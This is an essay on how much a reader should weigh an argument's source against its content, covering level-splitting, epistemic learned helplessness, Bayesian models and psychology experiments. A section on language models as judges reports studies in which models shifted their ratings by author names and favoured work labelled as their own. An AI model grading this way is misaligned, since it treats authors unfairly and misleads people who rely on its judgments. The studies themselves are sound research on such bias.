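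If the altitude doesn't affect what Aisha should believe about the fuel, it may still affect what she should believe about herself. *Level-splitters*, including Lasonen-Aarnio, think she should be confident that she has enough fuel while also thinking that her evidence may well not support this. Others, called *steadfasters*, think she should dismiss the warning altogether.

Level-splitting has some strange results. In an example from Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, a detective believes that the butler is innocent and also believes that this belief is irrational. He decides to let the butler go and advises his colleagues to stop him. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz points out that a pilot in Aisha's position could also give herself an excellent record by believing her conclusion on each flight and marking it as correct. After enough flights, she would infer that the altitude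 had never affected her.

On Lasonen-Aarnio's account, Aisha's confidence looks so bad because, although she has responded correctly to her evidence, she has shown a tendency to ignore warnings about her own reasoning. That tendency will usually serve her badly, and we can criticise it even when it leads her to the right belief. This explains why setting off for Hawaii would be reckless. But if Aisha wants advice she can follow in the cockpit, "heed such warnings" is better than "ignore them when you have in fact reasoned well".

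The two sides may partly have different reasoners in mind. Schwarz, in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, starts with the logically omniscient reasoners of standard probability theory, for whom nothing could be evidence that 23 × 17 isn't 391. If they knew they were perfect, they could ignore any suggestion that they had got it wrong. Limited reasoners like us can't always believe what our evidence supports. If a mass of statistics strongly supports a surprising hypothesis but you don't have time to do the analysis, you shouldn't be confident in the hypothesis. Schwarz concludes that evidence about mistakes matters for limited reasoners, and also for perfect ones who don't know that they are perfect. He adds that it is hard to say how much it should matter without a good model of limited reasoners.

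### Treating one's own reasoning as an instrument

Schoenfield explains why the standard theory has so much trouble with pilots who are warned that they may be short of oxygen. On the ground, a pilot who can do the sums already thinks certain readings would make it very likely that she had enough fuel. She doesn't think the state of her brain in the air could have any bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. So the plan she should expect to give her the most accurate beliefs is to follow the readings and ignore the warning.

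Bad eyesight causes no such trouble. If a wall looks red to you and you then learn that your colour vision is no better than chance, you go back to what you thought before you looked. The look of the wall was a piece of evidence that you picked up along the way, and you can discount it. Schoenfield tries to treat reasoning in the same way:

1. The pilot starts out 50% sure that her readings support "enough fuel" rather than "not enough".
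2. She thinks it through, treats her verdict as the reading of an instrument, and becomes confident that they support "enough".
3. She learns about the oxygen, discounts the verdict and returns to 50%.

The first step undermines the second, although the procedure looks like ordinary updating. If the pilot should start out undecided about which answer the readings support, she should also be undecided about the fuel when she has only the readings. That means the readings alone support neither answer. A pilot who has followed the reasoning this far knows this, so she can't judge that they support "enough fuel", as the second step requires.

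Schoenfield distinguishes the opinions people have at once from those they would reach on reflection. If someone asks the pilot before the flight what certain readings would mean, she doesn't know within five seconds, but she does once she has had time to think. Her immediate opinion is that the readings probably mean there is enough fuel if that is what she will conclude on reflection, so she treats her considered opinion as expert advice. When she hears about the oxygen, she stops trusting that opinion. The contradiction doesn't arise because she was unsure at the start what her considered opinion would be, not what rationality requires.

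She offers this only as a sketch of what she does when she gives up a belief, not as a theory of how ideal reasoners should behave. But it fits people who read arguments, since they seldom know what they will think of an argument until they have worked through it.

### What happens to the source

Suppose that a reader correctly checks a valid proof and then learns that its author is careless. If evidence screens off judgment, the reader can stay certain of the theorem, even if he learns that he was drunk when he read the proof. A level-splitter would let him wonder whether he had checked the proof properly, but not doubt the theorem for that reason. On Kelly's view, the author's carelessness could lower the reader's confidence a little, because it gives him some reason to think he missed a mistake, but it would matter less the clearer the proof was.

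Under White's rule, the author matters only if they affect how reliable the reader is. They might do so by being good at hiding mistakes, for instance, or by having taught the reader how to look for them.

The author matters most to a calibrationist who takes into account how likely the conclusion was beforehand, because the author's record helps to set that starting point. The imperfect check described earlier works this way, and it left the careless author's argument 33% likely to be sound. On this view, a reader who usually catches half of all flaws should be only 33% confident in the argument, even if it has no flaw and he followed every step correctly.

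## The view that a convincing argument may be set aside

Aisha and the drugged logic student had unusual reasons to doubt themselves. According to the fifth position, a sober, well-rested reader can have a similar reason, because in some subjects bad arguments may convince them as easily as good ones. Such a reader can find nothing wrong with an argument and still reasonably keep their original belief.

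Scott Alexander defends this view in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained to him that many people lack the basic skill of believing a conclusion once someone has proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but decided a few hours later that teaching most people this skill would be a terrible idea. He thinks he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, and that experts could do the same to him.

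He came to this view through books about the ancient world. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been so dumb. The replies to the rebuttals then made him feel silly for ever doubting Velikovsky, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

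He escaped by reading other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike all at once. Most of these arguments had to be wrong, yet all of them had seemed practically proven, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying it, so he decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. If you show him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what the textbooks describe, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

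### What a feeling of conviction is worth

Alexander's reason fits in a parenthesis in his essay. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then the fact that an argument sounds convincing is no evidence either way, and he should keep his *prior*, the probability he gave the claim before he heard the argument. What counts is the likelihood ratio of his being convinced:

P(convinced | claim true) / P(convinced | claim false)

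By his own account, this ratio is 1 for arguments about the Bronze Age, however strongly they convince him.

The formula doesn't justify everything Alexander says. He would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person was right, but a ratio of 1 leaves a 2% chance at 2%. A reader's ratio is also unlikely to be exactly 1, even in a bad subject.

Someone who sets an argument aside can still consider who believes its conclusion. Alexander can't reliably assess an argument about the Bronze Age, so once he knows what the professors think, he hardly needs to hear the argument. Yudkowsky's Arthur hardly needed to know who had made the argument about rocks, because he could follow it himself.

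### How the arguer's skill changes the ratio

The ratio depends on the speaker as well as the listener. Suppose a skilled speaker convinces you 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. A clumsy speaker convinces you 60% of the time when he is right and 10% of the time when he is wrong. If you start out undecided:

| Speaker | Likelihood ratio if convinced | Your confidence if convinced | Your confidence if not convinced |
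|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled (95% and 80%) | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |
| Clumsy (60% and 10%) | 6 | 86% | 31% |

Being convinced by the clumsy speaker is much stronger evidence than being convinced by the skilled one, because he could hardly have convinced you if his claim were false. The skilled speaker would need to convince you with more than ten independent arguments for the same claim to equal one success of his. Her failures are stronger evidence than her successes, because she so rarely fails when she is right.

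The graph for this is a collider:

truth → conviction ← arguer's skill

Imagine that skilled speakers defend 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and clumsy speakers defend the same number of each. A speaker's skill alone is then no evidence of whether her claim is true. Suppose the skilled speakers convince you of 95 of their true claims and 80 of their false ones, while the clumsy speakers convince you of 60 true claims and 10 false ones. Of the 245 claims that convince you, 155 (63%) are true. The share is 54% for skilled speakers and 86% for clumsy ones. Once a claim has convinced you, learning that its speaker is skilled therefore lowers the probability that it is true, because her skill could have convinced you even if it were false.

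This assumes that, before you hear their arguments, skilled speakers are no more likely to be right than clumsy ones. People often argue well because they know the subject. If 80% of what skilled speakers defend is true, then a claim of theirs that convinces you is 83% likely to be true, almost as likely as the clumsy speaker's. So it matters whether a person's or an AI system's skill at arguing comes from studying the subject or from practice at persuading people.

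In *The Bayesian Prisoners’ Dilemma*, on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan applies similar reasoning to a friend. He says that a brilliant person's belief is evidence for a claim, but that the person's arguments should persuade you further only if they are better than you would expect from someone so brilliant. One of the smartest people he knows kept sending him links in support of "social justice", and Caplan came to think even less of the movement because he thought that if his friend couldn't defend it well, probably nobody could.

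The last column of the table supports the general idea only if the speaker is really trying to persuade. One commenter replied that people almost never make the best case they can for their views, least of all on social media, where they post mainly for social reasons. If the friend's links would fail to convince Caplan 60% of the time when the friend was right and 70% of the time when he was wrong, a failure should lower Caplan's confidence that the friend is right only from 50% to 46%.

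Another commenter asked what would happen if a complete idiot forwarded the same link. Caplan's rule seems to make the article more impressive in that case, even though the text is the same. But forwarding an article takes no skill at arguing. The skill that convinced the reader is mostly the author's, and it doesn't depend on who sends the link.

### Amateurs and experts

How much a convincing argument should move a listener also depends on the listener's skill. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that an amateur may dismiss a sufficiently sophisticated argument without finding the flaw. The less you know about a subject, the less it should surprise you that an argument against your view looks flawless. Fantl uses this to explain how we can know that things move even if we can't say what is wrong with a clever argument that nothing does.

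Suppose an amateur and an expert are both 99% sure of a claim and read an argument against it. Sound arguments look flawless to each of them 95% of the time. Misleading ones look flawless to the amateur 90% of the time and to the expert 5% of the time. If neither finds a flaw, the amateur should still be about 98.9% sure, but the expert should drop to about 84%.

The amateur is entitled to more confidence than the expert because the amateur has learned less from reading the argument. If the amateur then hears that the expert couldn't find a flaw either, that news is as strong evidence for the amateur as it was for the expert, and the amateur's confidence should fall to roughly the same level.

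### The errors this would protect

Alexander accepts that a reader who sets aside every argument in a subject will keep whatever mistakes they started with. He thinks people who never learn to set arguments aside are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He also notes that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles.

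The policy also seems to favour whichever view someone heard first. Imagine twins who are equally gullible about ancient history, one raised on textbooks and the other on Velikovsky. Each reads the other's books, finds them convincing and sets them aside, so they disagree for life. The best reply is that a prior is different from a first opinion. If the second twin should give no weight to arguments about ancient history, that includes Velikovsky's, and she should go back to what she would have thought without them. The professors' opinion should then move both twins in the same direction.

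That reply relies on the professors being right more often than not. A law student researching the history of eugenics commented on Alexander's essay that virtually everyone involved, from the US Supreme Court down, had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), only Pierce Butler dissented. He gave no reasons, so we don't know whether his dissent came from his Catholicism, his temperament or luck. A judge who distrusted clever arguments would have voted with Butler if he kept to Catholic teaching, but could easily have voted with the majority if he deferred to the scientists of the day.

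Yudkowsky argues that distrusting arguments is not a neutral starting point. In his parable *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated points out that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money two years later. He says that a virtuous sceptic who distrusts complicated arguments will expect another 144%, and that only people who believe in elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives and finances could expect anything different. An epistemologist answers that every prediction needs some theory to connect it with past observations. The spokesman's theory, that the payments will continue, is so simple that listeners may not notice they have accepted an argument.

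### Where to apply it

Alexander applies the policy narrowly himself. He trusts his reasoning in most cases and makes an exception for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He recommends much more caution to others, and says that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. His narrow use of the policy avoids most of the damage, but readers who follow it have to judge which subjects they are bad at, and they could be wrong about that too. They also have a motive to decide that they are bad at the subjects in which their opponents argue well. A reader who sets aside an opponent's arguments about tax because tax is confusing should also set aside the arguments about tax that they like.

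One way to spot a bad subject is to look at the style of argument people use in it. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, as excerpted in *Galaxy brain resistance*, asks how hard it would be to use a given way of thinking to argue for whatever you had already chosen for other reasons. "If your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing", he writes. In other words, they have a likelihood ratio of 1. He recommends holding fixed principles that override slick reasoning, and avoiding incentives that would distort your thinking. For example, he advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress on fully autonomous AI. Someone who adopts this rule doesn't have to assess each clever argument that their case is different, but they will also turn down any job for which that argument is right.

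Fixed principles make most sense where a mistake would be terrible. Alexander suggests that a very clever engineer may be easier to recruit as a terrorist because he has never been misled by arguments too hard for him to judge. He offers this as one possible explanation for a study's finding that many terrorists were engineers, but has no direct evidence for it. The engineer doesn't have to ignore the argument (a ratio of 1) to refuse, though. If he initially puts the chance that an attack would be justified at 0.1%, an argument with a ratio of 6 raises it to only about 0.6%.

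Alexander uses medicine as an example of responsible caution. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies and then, almost immediately, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. That error rate largely justifies the doctors' caution. They wait for repeated studies and for institutions to sift the results, so they can eventually change their minds without trusting their own reaction to each new paper.

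People who defer still have to choose whom to defer to, and some disputes have no established field with a good record. In *Trying to convince people you're right is underrated*, Yglesias (2026) discusses this problem in online debates about AI, where he thinks many people settle on one point and then side with whoever agrees with them about it. This works badly because a huge share of the people who hold any popular political view are ignorant or sloppy. He prefers to check who casually makes false statements about easily verified facts. This helps only if people who are careless about easy facts are also less reliable about hard ones, which seems likely, although a good propagandist could get all the easy facts right.

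### What would settle it

To find out how well a particular person judges arguments on a subject, we would need a record of the arguments they read, which ones convinced them at the time, and which conclusions later proved true. Suppose someone has read 40 arguments about medicine, 20 for claims that proved true and 20 for claims that proved false. If 18 of the arguments for true claims convinced her, and so did 15 of those for false claims, then true claims convinced her only 1.2 times as often as false ones, and she should mostly ignore her own reaction. If only 3 of the arguments for false claims convinced her, the ratio is 6 and she should give her reaction weight.

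The share of convincing arguments that proved right can't measure her judgment by itself, because it also depends on what she reads. If she reads mainly good textbooks, she might see 180 arguments for true claims and 20 for false ones. At the rates that gave a ratio of 1.2, 162 of the arguments for true claims and 15 of those for false claims would convince her. About 92% of the arguments that convinced her would then be right, compared with 90% of all the arguments she read.

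The pilot in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example knows how often pilots at her altitude calculate correctly. Hardly anyone has such figures for their own reading, but we can put an upper limit on how much more often true arguments convince you than false ones, without knowing which side was right. Suppose you read a separate case for each side of a set of yes-or-no questions, and both sides convince you on 80% of them. One side of every question is wrong, so false arguments convince you at least 80% of the time. True ones can't convince you more than 100% of the time, so they convince you at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, times as often. Alexander did something similar by accident when he read Velikovsky and his critics in turn.

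Some arguments will never have a record of their own. Alexander mentions the simulation argument, which suggests that we may be living inside a computer, and the doomsday argument, which uses our place in the order of human births to predict that humanity won't last very long. He has never heard a coherent argument against either, and has never met anyone who fully accepts them and lives accordingly. Nobody expects to find out soon whether they are right, so a reader would have to use the record of other arguments that seem similar. Someone who groups them with probability puzzles may reach a very different ratio from someone who groups them with prophecies.

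## How people weigh an argument against its source in experiments

The five positions are about what readers should do with facts about a source. Psychologists have measured what people actually do by showing them the same argument from different sources, and they have two rival theories to explain the results.

The older theory is the *elaboration likelihood model*, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo introduced in 1981 ("elaboration" means thinking hard about a message). According to this model, people weigh a message's arguments if they care about the issue and can follow the message. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. In a classic experiment, persuasion depended on the strength of the arguments when the issue mattered to the listeners personally, and on the source when it didn't. If the model is right, people who are paying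 attention already do roughly what Yudkowsky recommends.

Later versions of the model allow a source to influence careful readers too, for instance by changing how long they think. These readers may also treat the source as evidence, as when an attractive person advertises a beauty product, but its impact then simply adds to that of the other arguments.

On the rival Bayesian account, content and source multiply. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, start from the fact that readers usually see only a report of the evidence. If R is the probability that the source is reliable, then:

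P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × R + P(report | H, unreliable) × (1 − R)

The same formula with not-H gives the other half of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader starts out undecided, and an unreliable source is equally likely to make the report whether or not H is true. With invented figures for a weak argument (a ratio of 4 from a reliable source) and a strong one (a ratio of 49), the reader's confidence should be:

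| Source | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly reliable | 80% | 98% |
| 50% likely to be reliable | 65% | 74% |

Replacing the weak argument with the strong one adds 18 points when the source is certainly reliable but only 9 when it may not be. If the effects of argument and source were additive, the two gains would be equal. No argument from the second source, however strong, could take this reader past 75%.

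### Fifty studies and an energy drink

Hahn and colleagues tested this on 97 sixth-form students in South Wales, who read short dialogues and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, Dave says that a drug is safe because he has read that experiments found no side effects. Depending on the version, he read about one experiment or fifty, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from excitingnews@wowee.com. The other dialogues were about a genetically modified crop, a games console and a dress.

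Both the source and the number of experiments had a large effect on the ratings, and they interacted as the Bayesian account predicts. The published test statistics imply that strong evidence raised the ratings by about 2.3 points when it came from the reliable source and by about 1.3 when it came from the unreliable one.

The students were right to consider the source here. They couldn't look up the fifty experiments, so the source's reputation was evidence of whether the experiments had taken place. Yudkowsky would agree, since in his example Arthur ignores Barry's fame only after checking the references.

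In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated whether an energy drink called FIZZ would give them more energy, once after reading its slogan and again after reading a longer message. The strong message cited the drink's glucose content and tests in which athletes ran 6% faster. The weaker one quoted a football team and a tennis player, and the weakest said the bubbles made the writers tingle. Each message came from either a consumer watchdog or the same dubious email address.

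The weaker message changed people's beliefs by about 1.8 points more on an 11-point scale when it came from the watchdog. For the strong message, the source made a difference of about 0.7 points, which was not significant. This is weak evidence that a good argument makes its source irrelevant, because with only 20 people in each group, a gap had to reach about one point to count as significant. The students also had no way to check the athletes' times.

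Hahn and colleagues consider the result compatible with their account, because beliefs have less room to move near the ends of the scale. But in the table above, the source matters more for the strong argument than for the weak one. The opposite pattern may arise because a detailed message makes its sender seem more trustworthy, in which case the email's reliability would have changed as people read it.

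### Testing the two theories together

*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* (Madsen and Wong, 2023) tested the two theories against each other on 260 people. Each participant read four stories in which a man advises a woman on a purchase or a bet, such as which headphones to buy. The man was either honest and knowledgeable or deceptive and badly informed, and he offered either statistics or personal opinions. Half of the participants read about women who knew the subject and cared about the choice, and half about women who didn't. After each story, participants estimated how likely the woman was to follow the advice.

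The assumed starting point was 50%, and the estimates averaged 76% for reliable men and 33% for unreliable ones. The strength of the argument mattered much less, with averages of 61% for strong arguments and 49% for weak ones. Both effects appeared whether or not the woman was thinking hard. Under the elaboration likelihood model, as Madsen and Wong interpret it, the argument should have mattered only when she was thinking hard, and the source only when she wasn't. How hard she was thinking explained just one extra percentage point of the variation in the answers.

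The Bayesian account did better, but one of its predictions failed. It predicted that the effects of content and source would multiply, and they did so only in the stories about women who were thinking hard. In those stories, a stronger argument added 19 points when it came from a reliable man and 8 when it came from an unreliable one. In the other stories, the two effects added up. Madsen and Wong suggest that it takes effort to work out what a source implies about an argument.

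This tested the older theory rather indirectly, because reading about a keen and knowledgeable shopper doesn't make the reader think any harder. The study measured how people expected somebody else to respond. The design may also have exaggerated the effect of the source, since each story described the man's honesty and expertise separately and put his expertise last, where people were most likely to remember it.

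### When the message changes trust in the source

The FIZZ result suggested that a message can affect how far people trust its sender. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, using claims that people would find either expected or surprising. In one example, Michael is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and he says that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is lots to drink or, in another version, valium.

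One group rated the claims from 0 to 10 before and after learning who made them. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. In a replication, the changes were +2.2 and −1.7. People therefore treated an unreliable source's support for a claim as evidence against it.

Another group rated the sources before and after learning what they claimed. Expected claims raised trust by about half a point, and surprising ones lowered it by 1.1 points. The replication confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the fall, perhaps because its participants found the surprising claims less surprising. In a final experiment, people judged a claim about an unfamiliar heart drug or some other neutral topic. They found it about 0.6 points more convincing when the same speaker had just said something expected than when the speaker had said something surprising,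 although the researchers never asked them about the speaker's reliability.

It is reasonable to trust people less when they say things that are probably false. But this can increase disagreement between people who start with different views. Suppose Ann is 80% sure of a claim and Ben is 20% sure. One commentator asserts the claim and another denies it. Ann and Ben both think each commentator is 50% likely to be reliable, where a reliable commentator is always right and an unreliable one flips a coin.

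1. The two reports cancel out, so Ann stays at 80% and Ben at 20%.
2. Ann now thinks that the commentator who agrees with her is 53% likely to be reliable and the other only 13%. Ben thinks the reverse.
3. The commentators then disagree about a second, unrelated claim, on which Ann and Ben are both undecided.
4. Ann follows the commentator she trusts more and moves to 70%. Ben moves to 30%.

Ann and Ben have heard the same reports and followed Bayes' theorem throughout, yet they now disagree about something they used to agree on. This can happen without either commentator making a known mistake. As Collins and colleagues point out, people hear far more claims that merely seem wrong to them than claims they know to be false, so disagreements have many chances to develop this way. Ann and Ben would diverge even faster if each came to treat what the other side's commentator says as a reason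 to believe the opposite.

Counting doubts about a claim twice would also make the problem worse. Suppose Ben hears only the commentator who asserts the first claim. A correct update raises his confidence in the claim from 20% to 43% and lowers his trust in the commentator from 50% to 29%. If he instead lowers his trust first, and then uses the lower figure to update his confidence in the claim, that confidence rises only to 31%. A reader makes the same mistake by deciding that an author must be a crank because the conclusion is absurd, and then discounting the argument because a crank wrote it. Collins and colleagues asked separate groups about the claims and the sources, so their results can't show how common this mistake is.

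### Attacks on the speaker

Experiments have also tested *ad hominem* arguments, which attack the speaker. *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) reports a study in which 32 students read dialogues where one person has heard a man recommend Ford cars and another replies that he "doesn't know the first thing about cars". On average, the students put the first person's confidence in the recommendation at 50% before the attack and thought it should be 37% afterwards. Some attacks broke a rule of fair discussion by dismissing a speaker before the discussion could start. These worked about as well as a legitimate attack on a scientist who had twice been caught tampering with her results.

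A Bayesian model accounted for 96% of the variation in the average answers, but Oaksford and Hahn had only eight averages to explain and adjusted four starting beliefs by hand to fit them, which makes the close fit less impressive. They didn't measure those beliefs, so we can't tell whether the attack only undercut the man's recommendation or made people think worse of Fords than if he had never spoken.

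Harris, Hsu and Madsen (*Because Hitler did it!*, 2012) ran a stricter test, using arguments that appeal to Hitler's example. The force of "Hitler did it" should depend on how much more often he did bad things than good ones, as the smoking ban illustrated. They calculated how convincing the argument should be, using probabilities the participants stated in two experiments and frequencies they gave the participants in a third. The participants' ratings closely matched these predictions, which had no adjustable parameters.

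Courts sometimes tell jurors to ignore evidence of a witness's bad character. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, doubt that jurors can do this, because people in their experiment were extremely sensitive to whether such evidence was relevant. But the experiment used everyday arguments, so it doesn't show how jurors respond to a judge's instruction. A court could also have good reasons to exclude relevant evidence, for example if jurors tend to give it too much weight.

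These studies show that people discount testimony from speakers with bad records, which all five positions allow. They can't show that people still discount an argument after checking it, because the man who recommends Fords gives no argument. Oaksford and Hahn discuss a case in which attacking the source should have little force. If a doctor who smokes advises a patient to stop smoking, the doctor's habit hardly matters, because the patient already knows that smoking is harmful. In their calculation, learning that a source is only 50% likely to be reliable lowers confidence in the claim from 99.5% to 75% for someone who began undecided, but only from 99.9% to 92% for someone who began at 80%.

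### Language models as judges

People increasingly use AI language models to grade essays, review papers and compare answers. Researchers can test whether the author's name affects a model's judgment by giving it the same text in separate conversations and changing only the name. This is hard to do with people because they may remember the text from the first reading.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, under ten descriptions of the author. Average agreement was above 90% without a named author, but fell when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement in favour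 of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" to 0% when the prompt attributed it to a person from China.

No sensible discount for unreliability could produce that last result. DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, which has nothing to do with whether the statement was well argued. If anything, a claim is usually stronger evidence when it goes against what people would expect its author to say.

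These models are now old, but newer ones also respond to names. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the quality of four pieces of his own writing out of ten. The pieces included an exam answer and an extract from an unfinished book. He changed only the filename to, for example, "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_Claude", and collected 10,944 marks. The average effects were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the filename could shift Sonnet's average mark for a single document by as much as 0.85.

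The effects also changed direction from one text to the next. Compared with "Sergey", the name "Chen" raised Gemini's mark for the exam answer by 0.24 and lowered its mark for the book extract by 0.35, so the two effects nearly cancel out in the overall average. Readers who miss flaws have a good reason to consider an author's record, but a first name or surname in a filename gives no information about that record. The quality of the writing is also entirely on the page, so the name should not have affected these models' marks, but it did.

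Models may also favour work labelled as their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the clues of writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own selections. With labels, they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whoever had made them. Popov found no consistent preference of this kind for his human-written texts, so it may depend on the task or on how the model is given the label. Either way, anyone who uses a model as a judge can leave out the author's name.

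### An experiment that would test screening off

Most of the human studies used bare claims or short arguments with premises that participants couldn't verify. Collins and colleagues themselves note that it is less obvious why a source should matter when an argument is deductively valid or the reader can check all the facts. To find out what people do then, researchers would need arguments that participants can check, and would need to know how well each participant checks them. One possible design is:

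1. Write several hundred short arguments in elementary logic and arithmetic, and plant a flaw in some of them.
2. Attribute them to the careful and careless authors from the earlier example, and tell participants how often each is right (90% and 20% of the time). Each argument should appear under one author's name for some participants and under the other's for the rest.
3. Use a first round without names to measure how many flaws each participant catches.
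4. In a second round, have participants check each argument and record a verdict, then reveal the author and ask how likely the argument is to be sound.
5. For some arguments, also show participants an answer key that they know to be correct.

The answer key allows a direct test of whether people judge an argument on its merits. Once the key confirms that an argument is sound, its author should not affect how people judge it, so any remaining gap between their judgments of the two authors' arguments is a mistake.

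Without the key, how much more confident a participant should be in the careful author's arguments depends on how well that participant spots flaws. Someone who catches 80% of flaws and never rejects a sound argument should be about 98% sure of an argument that passes their check if it comes from the careful author, and 56% sure if it comes from the careless one. A participant who is 95% sure of both trusts their own checking too much, while one who is only 30% sure of the careless author's argument gives the source too much weight. Researchers couldn't distinguish these mistakes from reasonable caution in earlier experiments because nobody knew how good the participants' checks were.

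When participants learn the author's name also matters, because those who know it in advance may search the careless author's work harder, or skim it because they expect it to be wrong. An experiment could test this by showing a second group the names first and comparing how often they detect errors in each author's work.

Researchers could run the same test on language models at little cost. Popov's study comes close, but a piece of writing has no agreed correct mark, so he could show that a filename changed the marks but not which mark was more accurate.

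## Whether a check can be independent of those who taught the checker

Outside an experiment, readers rarely have an answer key, so they have to judge an argument by standards they learned from other people, often the same people who taught them the argument.

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate work. As he recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, he chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask of any claim whether it was analytic or synthetic. An analytic sentence, such as "Pediatricians are doctors", is true because of what its words mean. The truth of a synthetic one, such as "Pediatricians are rich", also depends on how the world is. (Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic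 Distinction* (2003).)

In his second year Cohen read an article by W. V. Quine, who denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen didn't want Quine to be right, but he also didn't want to believe something just because he wished it were true. He studied Quine's arguments carefully, read articles by critics and by a partial supporter, and decided that the arguments were not good. He had done what people mean by judging an argument on its merits.

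But he also knew that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and he didn't think this was an accident. He concluded that, in some sense, he accepted it because he had studied at Oxford. This disturbed him, since studying at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. It was no comfort that Oxford students may have heard a deeper case for the distinction than Harvard students did, since Harvard students had presumably heard an equally deep case against it.

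Cohen thinks the problem is much wider than philosophy. He imagines identical twins separated at birth, one raised as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Then each realises that she would have her sister's faith if they had swapped homes. Someone who would have thought the Earth flat if flat-earthers had raised him needn't worry, because he can point to overwhelming evidence that it is round. The twins have no such advantage over each other. Cohen's argument has three premises:

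1. It is not rational to believe one thing over a rival if you know you lack good reason to.
2. You lack good reason if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds than those who hold a rival one.

It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. Cohen isn't sure the argument is sound, but he finds the premises hard to fault and the conclusion hard to accept.

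### One source for the argument and the standards

In the earlier model of an imperfect check, a source affected the result only through the soundness of its arguments. A community that also trains the reader affects the result in a second way:

community → soundness of the argument → result of the check ← reader's standards ← community

An argument may now pass because it is sound, or because the community taught the reader to overlook what is wrong with it.

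Suppose that Oxford and Harvard each have an argument, that exactly one of the two is sound, and that nothing else favours either. An Oxford student always accepts Oxford's argument if it is sound, but also accepts it 80% of the time if it is flawed. She is harder on Harvard's argument, which she rejects 90% of the time if it is flawed and 60% of the time if it is sound. She reads both, accepts Oxford's and rejects Harvard's. The probability of this outcome is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 if Oxford's argument is sound, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if Harvard's is. She should therefore be only 65% sure that Oxford's argument is the sound one, even though it seems to have won easily.

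A Harvard student with the opposite habits reads the same two arguments and reaches the opposite verdict. If the two students' mistakes are otherwise unrelated, his verdict cancels hers, and anyone who knows both verdicts should go back to 50%.

### When an influence is a reason for doubt

Roger White begins *You just believe that because* (2010) with his belief that his friend Tom's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief. Going to Oxford explains Cohen's belief without justifying it, but every belief has some causes like that, so such causes can't all be grounds for doubt.

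White thinks that such causes give reason for doubt only through something else, such as disagreement. He considers a version of Cohen's case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White agrees that this would undermine Cohen's belief, but he thinks that attempts to explain this lead back to disagreement.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that people can have reason to worry even when nobody disagrees with them. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent wouldn't be reassuring. She treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two kinds of evidence of error. On either account, studying at Oxford matters only if it suggests that Cohen reached his view unreliably. Unlike a counterexample, it isn't direct evidence against the distinction.

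Vavova describes an experiment to show when it does suggest this. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and come away convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that the video contained subliminal messages for half the participants, and that everyone who saw them found the data compelling. They can't say which group you were in. You can't reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy works and so you must have been lucky.

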